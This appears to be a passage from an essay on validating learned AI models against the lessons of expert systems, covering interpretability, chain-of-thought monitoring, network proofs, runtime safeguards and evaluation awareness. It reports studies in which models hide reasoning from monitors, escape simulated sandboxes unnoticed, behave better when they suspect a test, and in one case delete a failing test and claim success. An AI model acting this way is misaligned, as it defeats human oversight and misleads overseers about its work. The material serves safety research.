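Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully how networks work by breaking them into understandable parts, but a complete account has proven difficult. In December 2026 the team announced that it was now focusing on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons, including a growing need to investigate misbehavior and a concern that reading a model's outputs will reveal less in future. *A Pragmatic Vision for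 Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a network's internal activity into English. It uses two language models trained together. The first receives the numbers that a network computes at one point in its work and describes them in words. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented internally that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

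These descriptions are useful clues, but a reviewer can't treat them like the written rules of an expert system, which are the rules the engine runs. The training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers and does not directly reward a truthful explanation.

Correcting what a model has learned is also harder than correcting an expert system, where a developer who finds a false rule can delete it. Researchers have tried to make language models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

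### Written reasoning and rule traces

An expert system reaches every conclusion by firing a rule, so it can print a complete list of the rules it fired. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought looks like the expert system's list. It can be incomplete, though, because a language model can solve part of a problem without writing anything about it.

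The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how much recent models can do without writing down their steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

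Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models omit such content without being told to.

OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing its steps down, and that later reinforcement learning can increase its ability to control what it writes. They call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. A suspicious passage in the written reasoning is still good evidence of a problem, but finding no such passage is only weak evidence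 that there isn't one.

### From anomaly checks to proofs about networks

Suppose a developer replaces the cooling rules with a small neural network. It takes the same four yes-or-no inputs, computes one score for "shut down" and another for "carry on", and gives whichever advice scores higher. Checks for contradictions and gaps found real mistakes in rules because people can write rules that conflict or leave cases out. Apart from ties, this network always gives exactly one piece of advice, even before training, so passing those checks is almost no evidence that its advice is correct.

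The developer can still run all sixteen cases and show the results to an engineer, who doesn't need to understand the weights. With continuous inputs there are too many cases to run, but the developer may be able to prove that the output stays within a limit.

Here is an invented network that controls a valve. Its inputs x and y are readings between 0 and 1, and it has two neurons:

a = max(0, x − y)
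b = max(0, x + y − 1)
valve command = a + b

The developer wants to prove that the command never exceeds 1.5. A quick method finds the range of each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the command lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method doesn't account for the fact that a and b can't both be 1.

An exact method considers whether each neuron is active, meaning above zero:

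| Active neurons | Valve command | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| a only | x − y | 1 |
| b only | x + y − 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2x − 1 | 1 |

The command never exceeds 1, which proves the requirement. But n neurons of this kind can have 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, the same kind of growth that made it hard to follow every chain of rules. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations.

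As with rules, a good program can avoid checking most of the combinations. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of networks that gave advice in an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The language model Kimi K3, which Henry mentions, has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 200 million times as many. Later proof tools can handle larger networks than Reluplex could, but they often prove only that the output is stable for inputs close to a chosen example.

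According to Schweiger and colleagues, a proof is possible if the inputs and outputs have a restricted range, the network is not too complex, and engineers can express both the network and its requirements mathematically. The valve network meets all three conditions. A camera system that detects other aircraft does not meet the third, because nobody has a formula for which patterns of pixels show a glider. Johnson's group had the same difficulty with diagnosis.

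### A guard around a learned controller

Rushby's split between minimum and desired competency avoids some of this difficulty. It concerns what a system does, not how it reaches its decisions, so it should work for a network that nobody can interpret. Schweiger and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a learned system used a camera to track a taxiway's centerline. A separate safeguard could let the system continue, slow it down or stop it, and this worked in simulation.

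With invented figures, the requirements for such a system might be:

| Kind | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum competency | The wheels never leave the pavement | A proof about the safeguard |
| Desired competency | The aircraft stays near the centerline and seldom stops without need | Many test runs of the whole system |

Suppose that the aircraft is rolling at speed v, that the safeguard takes t seconds to react, and that the brakes slow the aircraft at a constant rate a. The stopping distance is:

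d = vt + v² / (2a)

At 10 meters per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 2 meters per second squared, the aircraft travels 5 + 25 = 30 meters before it stops. If it is heading 5 degrees away from the centerline and rolls straight until it stops, it moves 30 × sin 5°, or about 2.6 meters, toward the edge. The safeguard must trigger the stop while the outer wheel is at least 2.6 meters from the edge. At half the speed, 0.8 meters is enough, so slowing down early can avoid an unnecessary stop.

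An engineer can verify these few lines of arithmetic without knowing why the network steers as it does. But the proof assumes that the brakes perform as specified. On a wet surface that halves the braking rate, the aircraft needs 4.8 meters to stop. The safeguard also needs a reliable measurement of the aircraft's position. If it gets this from the same camera as the network, a dirty lens could make both fail.

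This approach also requires a conventional way to judge the learned system's behavior and something safe to do when the judgment is unfavorable. An aircraft can stop on a taxiway, for example, but not in the air. Schweiger and colleagues doubt that certified backup controllers will be possible for every application. The approach is most useful where judging an answer is much easier than finding it, as in Rushby's example of plans for loading vehicles.

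AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers, are much harder to guard because nobody can list every harmful sequence of commands. Developers confine them to a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, and typically use another AI model to monitor their actions, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. This guard is also a learned model, and no one can prove that it meets a minimum requirement.

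In one AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor saw only their actions. They tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so even an unproven monitor is worth having.

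### Tests that a model can recognize

A validation scenario is good evidence only if the system would behave the same way in a real emergency. A rule base with a fixed firing order behaves the same way whenever it receives the same facts in the same order. Someone could write a rule that detects a test, but a reviewer could search for that rule.

Language models often notice signs that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, though that figure alone doesn't show that its behavior changed. Henry describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that comes closer to showing a change in behavior. The model did not misbehave in any of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and it said it suspected a test in more than 80 percent of them.

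The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to suppress this suspicion. The model misbehaved in 0 to 5 percent of scenarios under most settings, but in 8 or 9 percent under some. Random alterations had no such effect. If the unaltered model had misbehaved independently in 8 percent of such scenarios, its chance of passing all 100 would have been about one in 4,000. It therefore probably didn't pass by luck, but the result applies to a model that usually suspected it was being tested.

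Anthropic's researchers thought that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the altered model's worst result was no worse than its predecessor's, at about 11 percent. This is reassuring about the model's motives, but a safety reviewer would still need its failure rate in situations that don't look like tests.

A small experiment on a newer model suggests the same thing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When one added line identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

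Developers don't yet routinely report how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts received scores meaning that this awareness had shaped a real choice. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

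Studying real use avoids some of the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2 percent, and of evading monitors in about another 2 percent. Testers can also replay real conversations, which measures misbehavior more accurately, according to the research roundup *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*. Miller and colleagues had preferred data from real reactors for the same reason. Realism also makes a test harder for a language model to recognize. But severe accidents remain rare, so testers still have to invent most of those scenarios.

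Publishing the tests creates another difficulty. SAIC published its reactor scenarios so that others could reuse them, but a language model might now have read such a list before the test. The same roundup reports that training data describing monitors or the design of evaluations can lead models to evade the monitors and score as safer on benchmarks.

None of these results shows that a small network trained to spot aircraft behaves differently when engineers test it. The more familiar problem with such a network is that the test images may not resemble the images its camera captures in service.

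### Cheaper proofs for ordinary code

Conventional techniques still apply to the code around a learned model, as they did to everything in an expert system except the knowledge base. Verifying that code now takes much less effort. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such work used to take experts years.

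The proofs cover 239 points where test programs call the libraries. They show that a program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that they apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system.

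In the taxiing example, similar methods could help verify the code that reads the instruments, runs the network and applies the brakes. A project could now realistically prove that the safeguard always calculates the stopping distance correctly, which is a stronger claim than that its code never crashes. Johnson wanted a collection of verified inference engines in the 1980s, and verified software for running networks would be the modern counterpart. But a verified program can run a badly trained network correctly and still steer the aircraft toward the grass, just as a verified inference engine could fire a false rule.

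### Does the history mislead?

There is a good case that the history of expert systems is a poor guide to testing learned models, because learned models can be tested on far more cases. The blinded evaluation of MYCIN covered only ten patients. Zhang's study covered 8,600 sessions, and a network can be run many more times than that in a simulator. If Zhang's sessions were a random sample, a measured rate of 2 percent would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points.

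Learned models also fail differently. When no cooling rule applied, the operator got no advice, which at least showed that something was missing. A network gives an answer to almost any input, including one unlike anything in its training data, but it may also handle a case that nobody thought to write a rule for. Developers can train it on records of what happened without asking specialists to explain how they think, which removes one of the main obstacles to building an expert system. This works only where such records exist, and the missile defense system Parnas discussed would have had none from a real attack.

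Measuring how well checking methods work matters as much as it did then. Researchers now train faults into models on purpose and see whether auditors can find them, much as others planted faults in the battery system GIBUS. Shone and Dunlap found that reading individual neurons helped auditors discover such hidden behavior. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. These tests share a weakness with the GIBUS study, because planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

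The argument that the old problem remains is that somebody still has to specify what counts as a right answer, and more test runs don't settle that. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. A score based on whether the remaining tests passed would have counted this as a success. The rule about the corridor lamp went wrong in a similar way, because nobody had written down which faults mattered.

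Developers of a learned model decide which experts to follow when they choose its data and labels, rather than when they write rules. If physicians had labeled treatments for a learned version of MYCIN, they would still have disagreed about many of them. The developers would have had to choose whose labels to use, and the finished network would not show whose they had chosen.

Large-scale testing helps most when people can recognize a failure and failures are common enough to count. It helps much less with the rare catastrophes that concern safety regulators. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to estimate such risks from the structure of the learned program. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track structure as it appears during training and use it to calculate how often the finished model would fail catastrophically, even if no test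 had produced such a failure. This resembles a static check, but the methods it needs are still under development, and it would require a definition of catastrophic failure precise enough to calculate with.
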